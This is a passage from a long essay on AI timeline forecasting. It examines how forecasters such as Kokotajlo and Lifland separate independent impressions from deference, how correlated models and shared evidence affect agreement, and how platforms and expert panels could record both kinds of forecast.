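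Lifland's past forecasts give a rough idea of how the opinions of people around him may have affected his timeline. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060. He discounted the opinions of people working on AI and AI safety then, because he generally assumed they were biased towards short timelines or had entered the field because they already had them. In mid-2024 his AGI median fell from 2038 to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. The three-year drop therefore combines deference, arguments he heard from the same people and whatever else he has forgotten.

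The forecaster mentioned earlier, who publishes probabilities close to a "non-deference view", gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The forecaster thinks deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen the timeline by much. This usefully tells readers that the independent and all-things-considered forecasts are close, but not how close.

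When Epoch AI reviewed published timeline models, its staff weighted each model by how much they trusted it. The review warned that these weights didn't necessarily reflect the staff's all-things-considered timelines. Readers can learn from such weights which outside sources someone relies on and in what proportions, but not how far that person moved from their own impression. Someone could trust one model far more than the others and still give all of them together very little influence on their forecast.

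Of these accounts, only Kokotajlo's doubling time comes close to letting a reader work out what he thought before deferring to others, but he left out the figure he started from.

### Deference, shared evidence or shared models

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed reasons that affected both of them. METR had released a new version of its measurements, newly tested AI systems had done well, and both men now thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling faster. Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling time of five and a half months and now used four, while Lifland used four and a half. Without the listed reasons, an outsider might suspect that one was following the other.

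Their medians stayed about two years apart. If Lifland had been deferring heavily to Kokotajlo, the medians should have moved closer together, whereas news that impressed both equally could shift both dates by similar amounts. Shared evidence therefore explains the change better than deference does here.

Their longer record is harder to interpret. These are the AGI medians that Lifland and colleagues collected, although the definition of AGI varies somewhat in the early years:

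| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Approximate gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | 3.5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |

Up to April 2025 the gap shrank by 28 years, almost entirely because Lifland moved towards Kokotajlo. Deference could explain this, but so could rapid progress that Kokotajlo had expected and Lifland then noticed. Lifland mostly explains his changes by citing evidence of such progress. For example, he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how well AI would do on two sets of test questions, and later AI systems did better than he expected on a test of AI research skills.

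Lifland wrote that he had forgotten exactly why his median fell from 2050 to 2038, though he thinks the reasons probably included faster progress than he expected and Cotra's revised forecast. He can only partly explain this change and the one in mid-2024, which total 15 years of movement. If he had recorded an independent impression each time, he could at least say how much of the movement came from his own reading of the evidence.

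The two also influenced each other through arguments. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to a year later, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. He suspected it convinced him because other events, such as slower gains from the first stage of training AI models, had already shaped his intuitions. That April, Lifland moved his median to a year earlier after seeing the predictions from the group's models. Their medians moved towards each other, and both gave reasons that would count towards an independent impression.

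The gap has hardly closed since then. A commenter on the August update found this notable, given that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning, and one reply from the group suggested that its members discuss the disagreement more. Another commenter preferred forecasting groups to have varied views and no pressure to conform. Lewis's argument for splitting the difference supports Lifland's concern, because two well-informed people who respect each other have disagreed for years. But the lasting gap is reassuring for an outsider who wants to combine their forecasts, since it suggests that neither has simply adopted the other's date.

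People can also change their timelines together because they use the same model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters and compares it with the AI Futures Model, which has 33. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the smaller model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two may well share mistakes. If both predict automation around the early 2030s, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

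People who use the same model can still disagree. According to the METR note, changing one parameter alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In comments on the April update, the AI Futures Project traced nearly all of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's model dates to two inputs. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months with Lifland's four and a half moves Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. Changing this input too moves the date to December 2029, one month after Lifland's.

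The model's website lets visitors enter their own values, but someone who changes two of the 33 parameters still relies on Kokotajlo or Lifland for the other 31. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs gave dates 17 months apart. Many visitors could each feel that they had worked out their own timeline, even though their timelines would still move together when the group changed its defaults.

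Even a single forecaster can double count in this way. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting the automated coder, based on task length, coding uplift and company revenue, gave him roughly the same answer "independently", and he became slightly more confident. But all three used much of the same model, and he had chosen the inputs for all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. If the errors of three equally good methods have a correlation of 0.7, the earlier formula makes them equivalent to only about 1.25 independent methods, which could still justify slightly more confidence but not much more.

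### Data that would tell them apart

Dated forecasts with reasons attached would help separate these explanations. If many people shorten their timelines after a surprising test result but before any well-known forecaster has reacted, they are probably responding to the evidence. If they do so only after a well-known forecaster publishes a new date, deference becomes more likely. But well-known forecasters also react to test results, often within days, so the two events tend to happen close together.

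News that everyone expected shouldn't change anybody's forecast by much. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecasts, the group said it hadn't, because its forecasting model already assumes that more powerful AI systems will appear every few months. If people who hold the same assumption shortened their timelines after a respected forecaster expressed amazement at such a release, they would probably be responding to the forecaster.

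Forecasters could also say in advance what would change their minds. A reader of the April update asked the group for a measure of how sensitive its timelines are to various possible events. The reader inferred from the text that impressive new AI systems would move the timelines quite a lot and that the opinions of people at AI companies would move them only a little. Kokotajlo and colleagues said this was basically right. The reader didn't want exact figures, which can crowd out what forecasters really believe, but a rough figure would make the claim testable. For example, a forecaster could write that if Lifland's median moved three years earlier and he gave no reasons, hers would move six months earlier. That would be a deference weight of about one-sixth for changes in his forecast, and readers could check it against her later updates.

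An experiment could measure the same thing without relying on self-knowledge. Suppose a well-known forecaster is about to move her median from 2032 to 2029 and has written an explanation. Before she publishes it, experimenters record the medians of several hundred volunteers and randomly assign the volunteers to four groups. The first group sees nothing new, the second sees the explanation with every forecast date removed, the third sees only the new date, and the fourth sees both the explanation and the new date.

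If volunteers who see only the date move their forecasts a year earlier on average, and those who see nothing don't move, the first group has moved about a third as far as the date did. The shift among those who see only the explanation measures the effect of the reasons. If seeing both moves people no further than seeing the explanation alone, the date adds nothing for people who already have the reasons. Some volunteers who see the explanation may still trust its author on points they can't check, so the experimenters would also need to ask which claims persuaded them and why.

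The experimenters could test whether a shared model makes volunteers' dates agree by asking for their inputs as well as their dates and running the same inputs through a model with a different structure. If the dates clustered in the shared model but scattered in the other, the agreement would be partly due to the shared model. Volunteers would also have to label any inputs that came from other people, as Kokotajlo's doubling time did.

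## What the practice costs

To follow the norm, a forecaster has to form an impression, write it down before looking at other people's numbers, and label every figure she gives as either her independent impression or her all-things-considered forecast. Most people who quote an AI timeline do none of this, sometimes for good reasons.

### The work behind an impression

Forming an informed impression of AI timelines can take months. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post by someone who used to defer on the question, says a completely independent view would require ignoring every existing forecast, learning machine learning from scratch, and building a new model of how computing power scales. The post adds that nobody is proposing this. Aird's definition doesn't require it either, since a forecaster may use other people's models and arguments once she has judged them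 for herself, but judging them is also slow.

In the comments on his 2021 post *Independent impressions*, Aird wrote that it would be "very inefficient and ineffective" for everyone to form well-informed impressions of every topic that bears on their choice of career. He would rather have some people study overall strategy while others learn how US politics works, and he thinks the case for specialising gets stronger as the community grows. Another commenter compared the problem to taking a doctor's advice about a minor ailment, where he doesn't think checking the doctor's reasoning is worth his time.

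Forming an independent impression may also do little for the forecaster who puts in the work, as in information cascade models where evidence takes effort to get. Most of the benefit goes to readers, who get one more estimate that doesn't depend on the others.

The best reply is that nobody has to form an independent view. A forecaster can say she has none and name her source, as Clarke recommends. "I go by the Metaculus median" takes a few seconds to say, and listeners then know not to count it as a second opinion. Naming the source matters because "I defer to the experts" could mean Metaculus, Yudkowsky or, in the LessWrong post's example, a typical machine learning professor who has thought about timelines for no more than twenty minutes.

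People can also work through only part of an argument. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, recommends keeping a map of the steps you haven't worked through or are taking on faith. A forecaster might have checked how fast spending on AI chips is growing but accepted someone else's estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. She wouldn't have an independent impression of when AGI will arrive, but she could tell readers which part of the argument she checked.

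How much further to go depends on the person's job. One comment in the discussion *Dangers of deference* advises researchers who hope to make new discoveries to be especially wary of deferring on the topics they plan to specialise in. The LessWrong writer reached a similar view after half-seriously considering rolling a die to decide whose timeline to adopt. The writer argues that people need to understand why the experts believe what they do in order to do useful work, but doesn't claim to be likely to forecast more accurately than the experts.

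### Weak impressions and the simple average

If everyone does publish an impression, many of the impressions will be poor. Suppose three forecasters have studied AI timelines and their medians are typically off by six years. Nine others have read a few headlines, and theirs are typically off by 24 years. All twelve make independent errors. With equal weights, the typical error of the average is

√(3 × 6² + 9 × 24²)/12 ≈ 6.1 years

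The average of the three informed forecasters is off by only 3.5 years, so adding the other nine nearly doubles the error. A reader who knows each forecaster's typical error can avoid this by weighting each impression by one over the square of that error, which gives a weak impression a sixteenth of the weight of an informed one.

| Numbers the reader combines | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
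| Three informed impressions | 3.5 years |
| All twelve impressions, with equal weights | 6.1 years |
| All twelve impressions, with weights for reliability | 3.2 years |
| Three informed impressions and nine copies of one of them, with equal weights | 5.0 years |

The last row is a problem for the norm, because the simple average would have been more accurate if the nine had quietly copied one of the informed forecasters instead of reporting their honest impressions. But readers would then have seen ten identical dates and placed far too much confidence in them. If the nine had said whom they were copying, readers could have left them out and been back at 3.5 years. So for people who know very little about a question, naming a source is better than guessing.

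Moderately informed people don't cause this problem. Adding one more independent impression to the simple average of a large, equally reliable group makes the average worse only if the newcomer's typical error is more than about 1.4 times everyone else's. Even inexact weights remove most of the added error. If the reader thinks the nine are typically off by 12 years when the true figure is 24, the weighted average is off by 4.0 years, which is still slightly worse than ignoring them.

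Even with perfect weights, the nine weak impressions only reduce the error from 3.5 years to 3.2. They help more when the informed forecasters share a mistake. If the three informed forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all relied on the same report, their average is off by 4.9 years. Adding the nine with the right weights reduces that error to 4.2 years, provided the nine haven't made the same mistake.

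In practice, readers have to guess who is reliable. In *EA should blurt*, Rob Bensinger (2022) urged effective altruists to voice objections as soon as they think of them, without first working out whether someone has a good answer. One reader replied that most people's first reactions are wrong, and that more of them would make the good ones harder to find and crowd out careful work, reducing the reward for it. Bensinger answered that writers can state at the top how seriously to take a comment, and that the forum's votes, tags and filters can do most of the remaining sorting.

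Stating at the top how much thought went into a forecast works well for timelines. A reader who sees "2040, after half an hour's thought" knows roughly how much weight to give the date. Votes are a poorer guide to that. Another commenter on the same post complained that, after a recent scandal, critical posts were getting plenty of upvotes regardless of their validity, while replies criticising those posts got few.

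### How readers handle two figures

Even a well-informed forecaster's two numbers can confuse people. The closest research concerns elections, where forecasters can turn the same polls into either an expected share of the vote or a probability of winning. An expected 55% of the vote with a margin of error of two points is the same projection as an 87% chance of winning, by the method in Messing (2018), *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast*.

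In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) surveyed 4,151 Americans and showed them hypothetical election projections as either a probability of winning or a share of the vote. Messing reports that 8.6% of the people who saw a probability mistook it for the candidate's vote share, while only 0.6% of those who saw a vote share made the opposite mistake. People who saw probabilities were also more certain that the leading candidate would win. Both figures were correct, but only the more dramatic one, the probability, had a detectable effect on how often people voted in a separate game that simulated elections. Participants voted less often as the probability moved away from 50%.

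Messing concedes that probabilities gave people a slightly more accurate sense of whether a candidate would win. But he notes that the results were the same when the researchers left out the margin of error, which suggests people mostly ignored it. If readers skip a margin of error, they may also skip the words "independent impression". The two numbers in a timeline may also be easier to mix up than the two in an election forecast. A reader might notice that 87% is an implausible vote share, but nothing about 2045 and 2039 shows which is the independent impression.

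The wording around a number also affects how far people trust it. Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, compared statements about the world, such as "there is a 60% probability", with statements about the speaker, such as "I am 70% certain". People thought estimates of how long a task would take were more reliable when worded the first way. So a forecaster who writes "there is an even chance of AGI by 2045, but I believe 2039" may lead readers to trust 2045 more, even though she would bet on 2039.

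Careful writers can still report two figures without trouble. In *Democracy's Revenge*, Shenk (2016) took three sentences to quote two forecasts of Donald Trump's chances from the website FiveThirtyEight and explain the difference. One used only polls and gave him 14.8%. The other also included factors such as the economy and gave him 18.3%. The journalists who misreported the AI Futures Project's dates had a harder job because they had to distinguish between several people, milestones and statistics.

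A forecaster can help readers tell the two numbers apart by giving the one she would act on first and explaining in the same sentence why her own impression differs: "I'd plan for 2039, though my own reading of the evidence, before I allow for what other forecasters think, points to 2045." Someone who quotes only the first half will still report the number she would act on.

### Claiming the closer number

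Publishing two figures also lets a forecaster cite whichever one looks better after the fact. Someone who had published both 14.8% and 18.3% as Trump's chance of beating Clinton could have pointed to the higher figure after he won, or to the lower one if he had lost.

The advantage can be large. Suppose a forecaster answers many yes-or-no questions about AI, each time with an impression of 30% and an all-things-considered forecast of 60%, and half of the events happen. One way to score her is to square the gap between her probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Her impressions average 0.29 and her all-things-considered forecasts 0.26. Someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25. But if she points to the 60% whenever the event happens and to the 30% whenever it doesn't, her average is 0.125. She would look as good as someone who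 gave the correct answer a probability of about 65% on every question, though she has shown no skill.

She can prevent this by saying in advance which number people should judge her on. The all-things-considered forecast is the obvious choice because it is the one she would bet on, but *Impression track records* argues for scoring impressions. People use track records to decide how much weight to give different sources, so they need to know whose own judgement is good. Grace also thought that forming good impressions and combining everybody's impressions into one judgement might be different skills. A forecaster can be scored on both numbers if she keeps two separate records and never moves a prediction from one to the other.

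Keeping two records is more work. Grace first guessed that it would be "probably too much effort, since we hardly manage to keep any track records". Readers also have to compare forecasts of the same kind. On Estimize, users who had seen other people's forecasts were individually more accurate. So a forecaster who always publishes her impression will tend to look worse than an equally good colleague who always publishes an adjusted number, and readers who don't know which kind each publishes may conclude she has poor judgement.

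### Impressions that people keep to themselves

Fear of looking foolish can keep people from reporting their most informative impressions. As Grace pointed out, someone whose impression differs from their belief already suspects that the impression is wrong, so reporting it will make them look worse. The risk to their reputation is greater the further the impression is from expert opinion.

If forecasters with outlying impressions stay silent, the impressions that do get reported are biased. Suppose experts favour 2033 and five forecasters have impressions of 2031, 2033, 2035, 2045 and 2055, which average about 2040. If the two with the latest dates say nothing, the other three average 2033 and seem to confirm the experts. Those three impressions are honest and independent, so checking them for deference would not reveal the bias.

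Bensinger wrote his post in November 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. He thought the movement suffered from excessive deference and rewarded people too little for speaking up when they might be wrong. He argued that keeping quiet can make sense for an individual, but that people who do so never learn whether their objections were any good. He also thought that people who blurted out objections to claims that seemed obvious had done much to make the movement's views accurate.

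His commenters described stronger pressures than embarrassment. One pointed out that a few funders control most of the money, so people censor themselves to fit what they imagine the funders want. Another said he found it easier to speak up because neither his job nor his social identity depended on the movement. A third had posted doubts about a senior FTX employee months earlier, but deleted the most detailed version after a few downvotes made him nervous. These are anecdotes, and FTX is an imperfect example. One reader noted that Bankman-Fried was exposed by an expert competitor, not by someone blurting out a first reaction. But people who work on AI safety often depend on the same few funders and employers, and could have similar reasons to keep an unusual timeline private.

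Modesty can also lead people to keep their impressions to themselves, as Zabel feared. Lewis thought this risk was fairly small because most people outside these communities are still far from modest. Another commenter on his essay supported this by citing a review that listed 45 studies in which people gave others' views too little weight and four in which they gave them too much. But this finding, like those from Weizsäcker's experiments, may not apply to people who have no impression of their own.

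Labelling the two numbers can reduce the embarrassment. A forecaster who says only "2055" may sound as if she hasn't heard what the experts think. If she says "2055 by my own reading, but I'd bet on 2040", she shows that she knows their views and takes them seriously. A funder who dislikes the 2055 may still hold it against her, but everyone else has less reason to think her foolish.

### Which number to act on

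Aird bases every decision on his all-things-considered belief. This is hard to fault for a private decision, such as how much to save for retirement, because the person wants the most accurate forecast she can get. Choosing a career or a research topic is different because many people face the same choice, and it matters how they spread out across the options.

A commenter on Aird's post argued that people should let their impressions guide those choices, because the community's work would then roughly match the range of its members' impressions. If everyone instead acts on much the same all-things-considered belief, too many people may prepare for the most likely scenario.

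Suppose 100 researchers can each prepare for AGI arriving either before 2035 or later. Sixty have the impression that it will come before 2035, and forty that it will come later. After comparing notes, they all put the chance of AGI before 2035 at 60%. If they follow their own impressions, 60 prepare for the earlier scenario and 40 for the later one, whereas all 100 prepare for the earlier one if they act on the shared forecast by choosing the likelier scenario. Assume the value of each kind of preparation grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so each extra person adds less than the last. The best split is then about 69 to 31. Following impressions achieves more than 99% of the best possible expected value, while putting everyone on the likelier scenario achieves 83%.

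Aird answered that a shared belief needn't lead to this kind of crowding. A group that gives "before" a 60% chance can still choose to split 69 to 31, as an investor spreads money over a portfolio. The commenter replied that people can do this only if they know how many others are already doing each kind of work. The commenter's rule of thumb was to follow the shared belief when there is an incentive to, such as a job offer, because the offer suggests that someone who can see the whole allocation thinks the area needs more people. But if a few funders control most of the money, taking the jobs on offer mostly means deferring to those funders.

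Aird also objected that people differ in what they are good at. In his example, Alice thinks X is most important and Bob thinks Y is, but Alice is much better suited to Y. If they respect each other's judgement, both may prefer that Alice work on Y and Bob on X, although neither would be acting on their own impression.

He agreed with the commenter's other two arguments, that people often work harder on plans that make sense to them and that they know their own impressions in more detail than other people's. Suppose a student gives up a doctorate because a forecaster she trusts expects AGI by 2033, without knowing what the forecaster thinks follows from that date. She may later learn that the forecaster thinks the most useful work before 2033 requires the training she gave up.

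Richard Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, suggests avoiding this problem by deferring to the advice of people with other worldviews, not to their probabilities. The forecaster whose own impression is 2045 and whose crowd says 2033 could average the dates and plan for 2039, but that plan might be too slow if the crowd is right and needlessly rushed if she is. If she instead asks what people on each side would do in her position, she may find a project that both consider worthwhile.

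Whether to act on an independent impression or an all-things-considered forecast depends on how much other people's choices will balance one's own. A student choosing among research topics that hundreds of others are also considering can reasonably follow her impression, especially if few people share it. A funder who controls most of the money in a field should use the all-things-considered forecast and spread the money across scenarios, because nobody else can make up for her mistakes.

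## How platforms and expert panels could collect both numbers

### What platforms and surveys record now

A student can follow her independent impression, and a funder can follow the all-things-considered forecast, only if someone has kept the two separate. The best-known forecasting sites collect one number from each user, who may or may not have seen the crowd forecast first.

On Metaculus, users answer a question about a date by entering a probability distribution, which they can change until the question closes. The site combines their answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When a question opens, the site hides this crowd forecast from everyone "for a while", so that the first few forecasts don't bias later ones. After that, users see it unless they hide it in their settings.

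Metaculus hides the crowd forecast for a period after a question opens, rather than until each user has answered. People who forecast in the first days therefore can't see it, but those who join two years later usually can. On a question that stays open for many years, these later forecasters can easily outnumber the early ones. Their forecasts also count for more in the median because they are newer.

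Metaculus uses the early forecasts for some purposes. According to its *Scores FAQ*, one type of score normally depends only on the forecast a user has in place when the site reveals the crowd forecast. The site has also run a tournament, announced in *Metaculus Launches Quarterly Cup Tournament*, in which it hid the crowd forecast for longer on many questions to help identify exceptional forecasters. The forecasts users enter before the reveal are blind, but they aren't necessarily independent impressions, because users are trying to be accurate and can take account of any forecast they have read elsewhere.

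Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project research programme, plots the average of the most recent 40% of its users' current forecasts. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) explains that the graph isn't meant to anchor forecasts, but gives no rule that users must forecast before seeing it. Users can't delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, so each user's first forecast stays on record, whatever they had seen when they made it.

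Good Judgment has also promoted Nonrival, an email newsletter that collects blind forecasts. Readers get background and several perspectives on a question, then make a prediction. Later in the week, a second email compares their prediction with the group's and highlights the most thoughtful reasons readers gave.

A prediction market records even less about what its users think. Traders buy shares in an outcome if they think the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high. Suppose the price implies a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. One trader's independent impression is 30%, but she has moved halfway towards the market and now believes 45%. Another trader arrived at 45% alone and gives the market no weight. Both sell, and an observer can't tell from their orders which of them adjusted for the market's view. A third trader who has fully adopted the market's 60% has no reason to trade,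 so the market has no record of her view. The Good Judgment Project once ran a market in which traders had to state their own probability before each order. That gives a number for each trader, but people usually look at the price before they decide to trade, so the number may already reflect it.

Surveys of AI researchers come closer to collecting blind forecasts. The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at machine learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give the probability that this will happen within certain numbers of years, and others give the number of years within which it has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Respondents don't see each other's answers.

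But the results of earlier surveys are public. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the median was 2061 in the first of these surveys and 2047 in the one from 2023. A researcher who answers next time may already have 2047 in mind. The first survey, reported by Grace and her colleagues in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also covered many narrower milestones that respondents expected within ten years. The paper pointed out that these would show how reliable each expert was, whereas a forecast for human-level AI can't be checked for decades.

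### Asking the same people twice

Some older methods already collect two forecasts from each person. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer a questionnaire privately. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually with the median, the spread and some of the reasons, and asks them to answer again. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median or average of the final answers. The anonymity lets experts keep or give up an unusual view without embarrassment.

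Delphi panels' final answers seem to be better than their first ones. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple combination of individual answers in twelve studies and lost in two, with two ties. One explanation is that the least accurate experts change their answers most when they see the summary, while the most accurate keep theirs. On Estimize, by contrast, letting users revise their blind forecasts hardly changed the average error.

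The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent relative of Delphi:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. For quantities, experts also say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range.
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare reasons and sort out any differences in how they read the question.
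3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator averages the second set. The experts don't have to agree.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that estimates tended to improve after discussion. Discussion would be especially useful for AI timelines, where two people's forecasts can differ by ten years because they mean different things by AGI. But it also makes the two sets of estimates harder to interpret. An expert may change her number because she had misread the question, heard a good argument, or seen that everyone else had said 2033. Only the last is deference, and neither method has experts report which reason applied.

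The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger staged exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute says that in 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and collected thousands of forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they could read what another team had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and there were prizes for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

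After months of this, few people had changed their minds. In the Institute's 2023 report on the tournament, the median expert on AI still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If either group had deferred heavily to the other, the two medians would have ended much closer together. But small changes after the first stage don't show that the first forecasts were independent. Someone who had adopted her colleagues' opinions before the tournament would have had little reason to change her forecast when she heard them again.

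The Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress. This comparison does not measure whether discussion helped, which would require scoring the same people's first and last forecasts on the same questions.

The comparison between rounds has to cover the same people, because participants drop out of long exercises. Suppose five experts give medians of 2030, 2032, 2034, 2045 and 2060, and the last two leave before the second round. The group's median falls from 2034 to 2032, although nobody has changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a newer version of Delphi that uses generative AI, partly to reduce dropout. An organiser using this version for AI timelines would need to keep the AI out of the first round, because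 a chatbot trained on published forecasts could easily repeat them to participants.

### Whether the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks for meta-predictions

The Institute has also run a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. Roughly once a month, 339 experts answer questions about AI, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They explain their answers in writing, and on many questions they give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median.

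Some of the questions are unusual meta-predictions. In one, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predict what percentage of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that each fits best. The Institute can score these predictions by polling the panel then, even if people never agree on whether progress was really rapid.

The answers are easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers of the Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), objected, the Institute corrected this to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% of them to say so anyway. Her expected percentage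 is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

which is half as high again as her own probability.

To detect deference, a survey would need to ask each expert what the other panelists are forecasting now. An expert is deferring if she knows that her colleagues say 2050 and moves her forecast towards theirs. Asking what she expects them to say in 2030 would mostly measure what she expects AI to be able to do by then.

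The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has since answered a question from its first survey again, less than a year later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier comparison, in which the researchers contacted people from a 2016 survey again in 2019 and found that their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence were about the same. Repeated answers show how much people's views change over time, but not why. The Institute published the panel's first results between the two surveys, so an expert who changed her answer could have been responding to new AI systems or to her colleagues' answers.

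### Four designs

A platform could learn more in at least four ways. The table compares them for a user answering a question about the date of AGI.

| Design | What it measures | Effect of forecasts the user has seen elsewhere | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind first forecast that the site locks, then a second forecast | Her view before and after she sees the crowd forecast | They may already have influenced the first forecast | Answer once before seeing the crowd forecast and once after |
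| Two labelled fields | Her independent impression and her all-things-considered forecast, as she understands them | They may pull her impression towards them without her noticing | Separate the two herself and keep both up to date |
| One forecast with a deference weight and a source | Her all-things-considered forecast, from which a reader can work out her impression | She may leave out sources she has forgotten or never noticed | Name a source and estimate how far it moved her |
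| One forecast with a meta-prediction | Her forecast and what she thinks other people believe | They make the meta-prediction more accurate, which may reveal what she has seen | Guess what the other forecasters will say |

The main advantage of a locked blind forecast is that forecasters don't have to reconstruct their independent impressions later. However, they must take the first number seriously. *New forecasters guide*, which introduces a procedure of forecasting, talking and forecasting again, advises people to "just get something down" because they will finalise it later. That is a good way to get beginners started, but people who follow it will enter placeholders as their first forecasts. The gap between the two forecasts would then mostly show how little thought went into the first.

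Two labelled fields would work on questions that have been open for years, when hardly anyone can still answer without having seen other people's forecasts. They are also the only design that directly collects the number Aird recommends reporting. But they depend entirely on the user's ability to ignore the forecasts she has seen, and experiments on hindsight and anchoring suggest that her impression will end up too close to the crowd forecast. Users will also sometimes misread the labels and fill in the wrong box, since even professional survey designers have described a prediction about a panel as a prediction about the world.

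A stated weight is quicker to enter, but it has a problem that doesn't show up when people give only a single date. Suppose the forecaster from the opening example describes her impression as a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the crowd's distribution is a narrower bell curve centred on 2033 with a standard deviation of five. She gives the crowd half the weight. If she averages the two medians, she gets 2039. If she instead averages the two probabilities for each year, her new median is the year t at which

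Φ((t − 2033)/5) + Φ((t − 2045)/15) = 1

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The solution is 2036. A reader who undoes a weight of one-half the first way when she applied it the second way would put her impression at 2039 instead of 2045. The site would therefore have to tell users which calculation it means. It would also have to store the source's forecast from that day, because "halfway to Metaculus" means something different once Metaculus has moved.

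A meta-prediction can't reveal an independent impression. Suppose two people both forecast 2039 and expect the crowd to say 2033. One may have started at 2045 and moved halfway toward the crowd's date, while the other worked out 2039 alone and ignored the crowd.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested another use of meta-predictions, called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters are scored on how well they predict one another's forecasts. People randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who were not scored. This makes the method attractive for questions that won't resolve for a long time. But it rewards the forecaster in the example for entering 2033 and not reporting her 2045. A platform that wants impressions should therefore ask for the meta-prediction in addition to a forecast. The Existential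 Risk Persuasion Tournament did this for its questions about extinction, asking participants for their own probabilities and for what they thought the others would say.

For a new question, a locked blind forecast labelled as an independent impression is probably best. This ensures that users haven't yet seen the site's crowd forecast on that page, and the label is a request to set aside anything they have seen elsewhere. For questions that are already well known, two labelled fields are a reasonable substitute.

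### A question about the automated coder

Suppose a platform uses this design to ask when the first automated coder, as the AI Futures Project defines it, will exist. No company is likely to actually have to choose between that AI and all its human software engineers, so someone has to judge when the milestone has been reached. The question could name a few judges, as Metaculus does with the "Resolution Councils" that settle some of its most important questions.

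The first screen gives the definition, the names of the judges and some relevant facts, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but no forecasts. The site hides the crowd forecast, other users' forecasts and the comments until the user has answered, even if the question has been open for years. Many visitors only want to read the crowd forecast, so a button lets them skip ahead, and the site marks any forecast they make later as "not blind".

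The second screen reads, "When would you expect this if you gave no weight to the fact that other people hold their opinions? You may use their reasons." The user enters the years by which she thinks there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an automated coder, in this example 2031, 2036 and 2050. She adds a few sentences of explanation and says she has spent about three hours on the question.

On the third screen, she ticks the forecasts of this or similar milestones that she has already seen, such as Kokotajlo's forecasts or the Metaculus question on AGI. This screen comes after her own forecast because a list of well-known forecasters would remind her of their dates. People who researched the question with a search engine or chatbot should say so too, since they have probably come across someone else's forecast.

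When a forecaster confirms her answers, the site locks and dates them. If she later fixes a typo, the correction appears next to the original.

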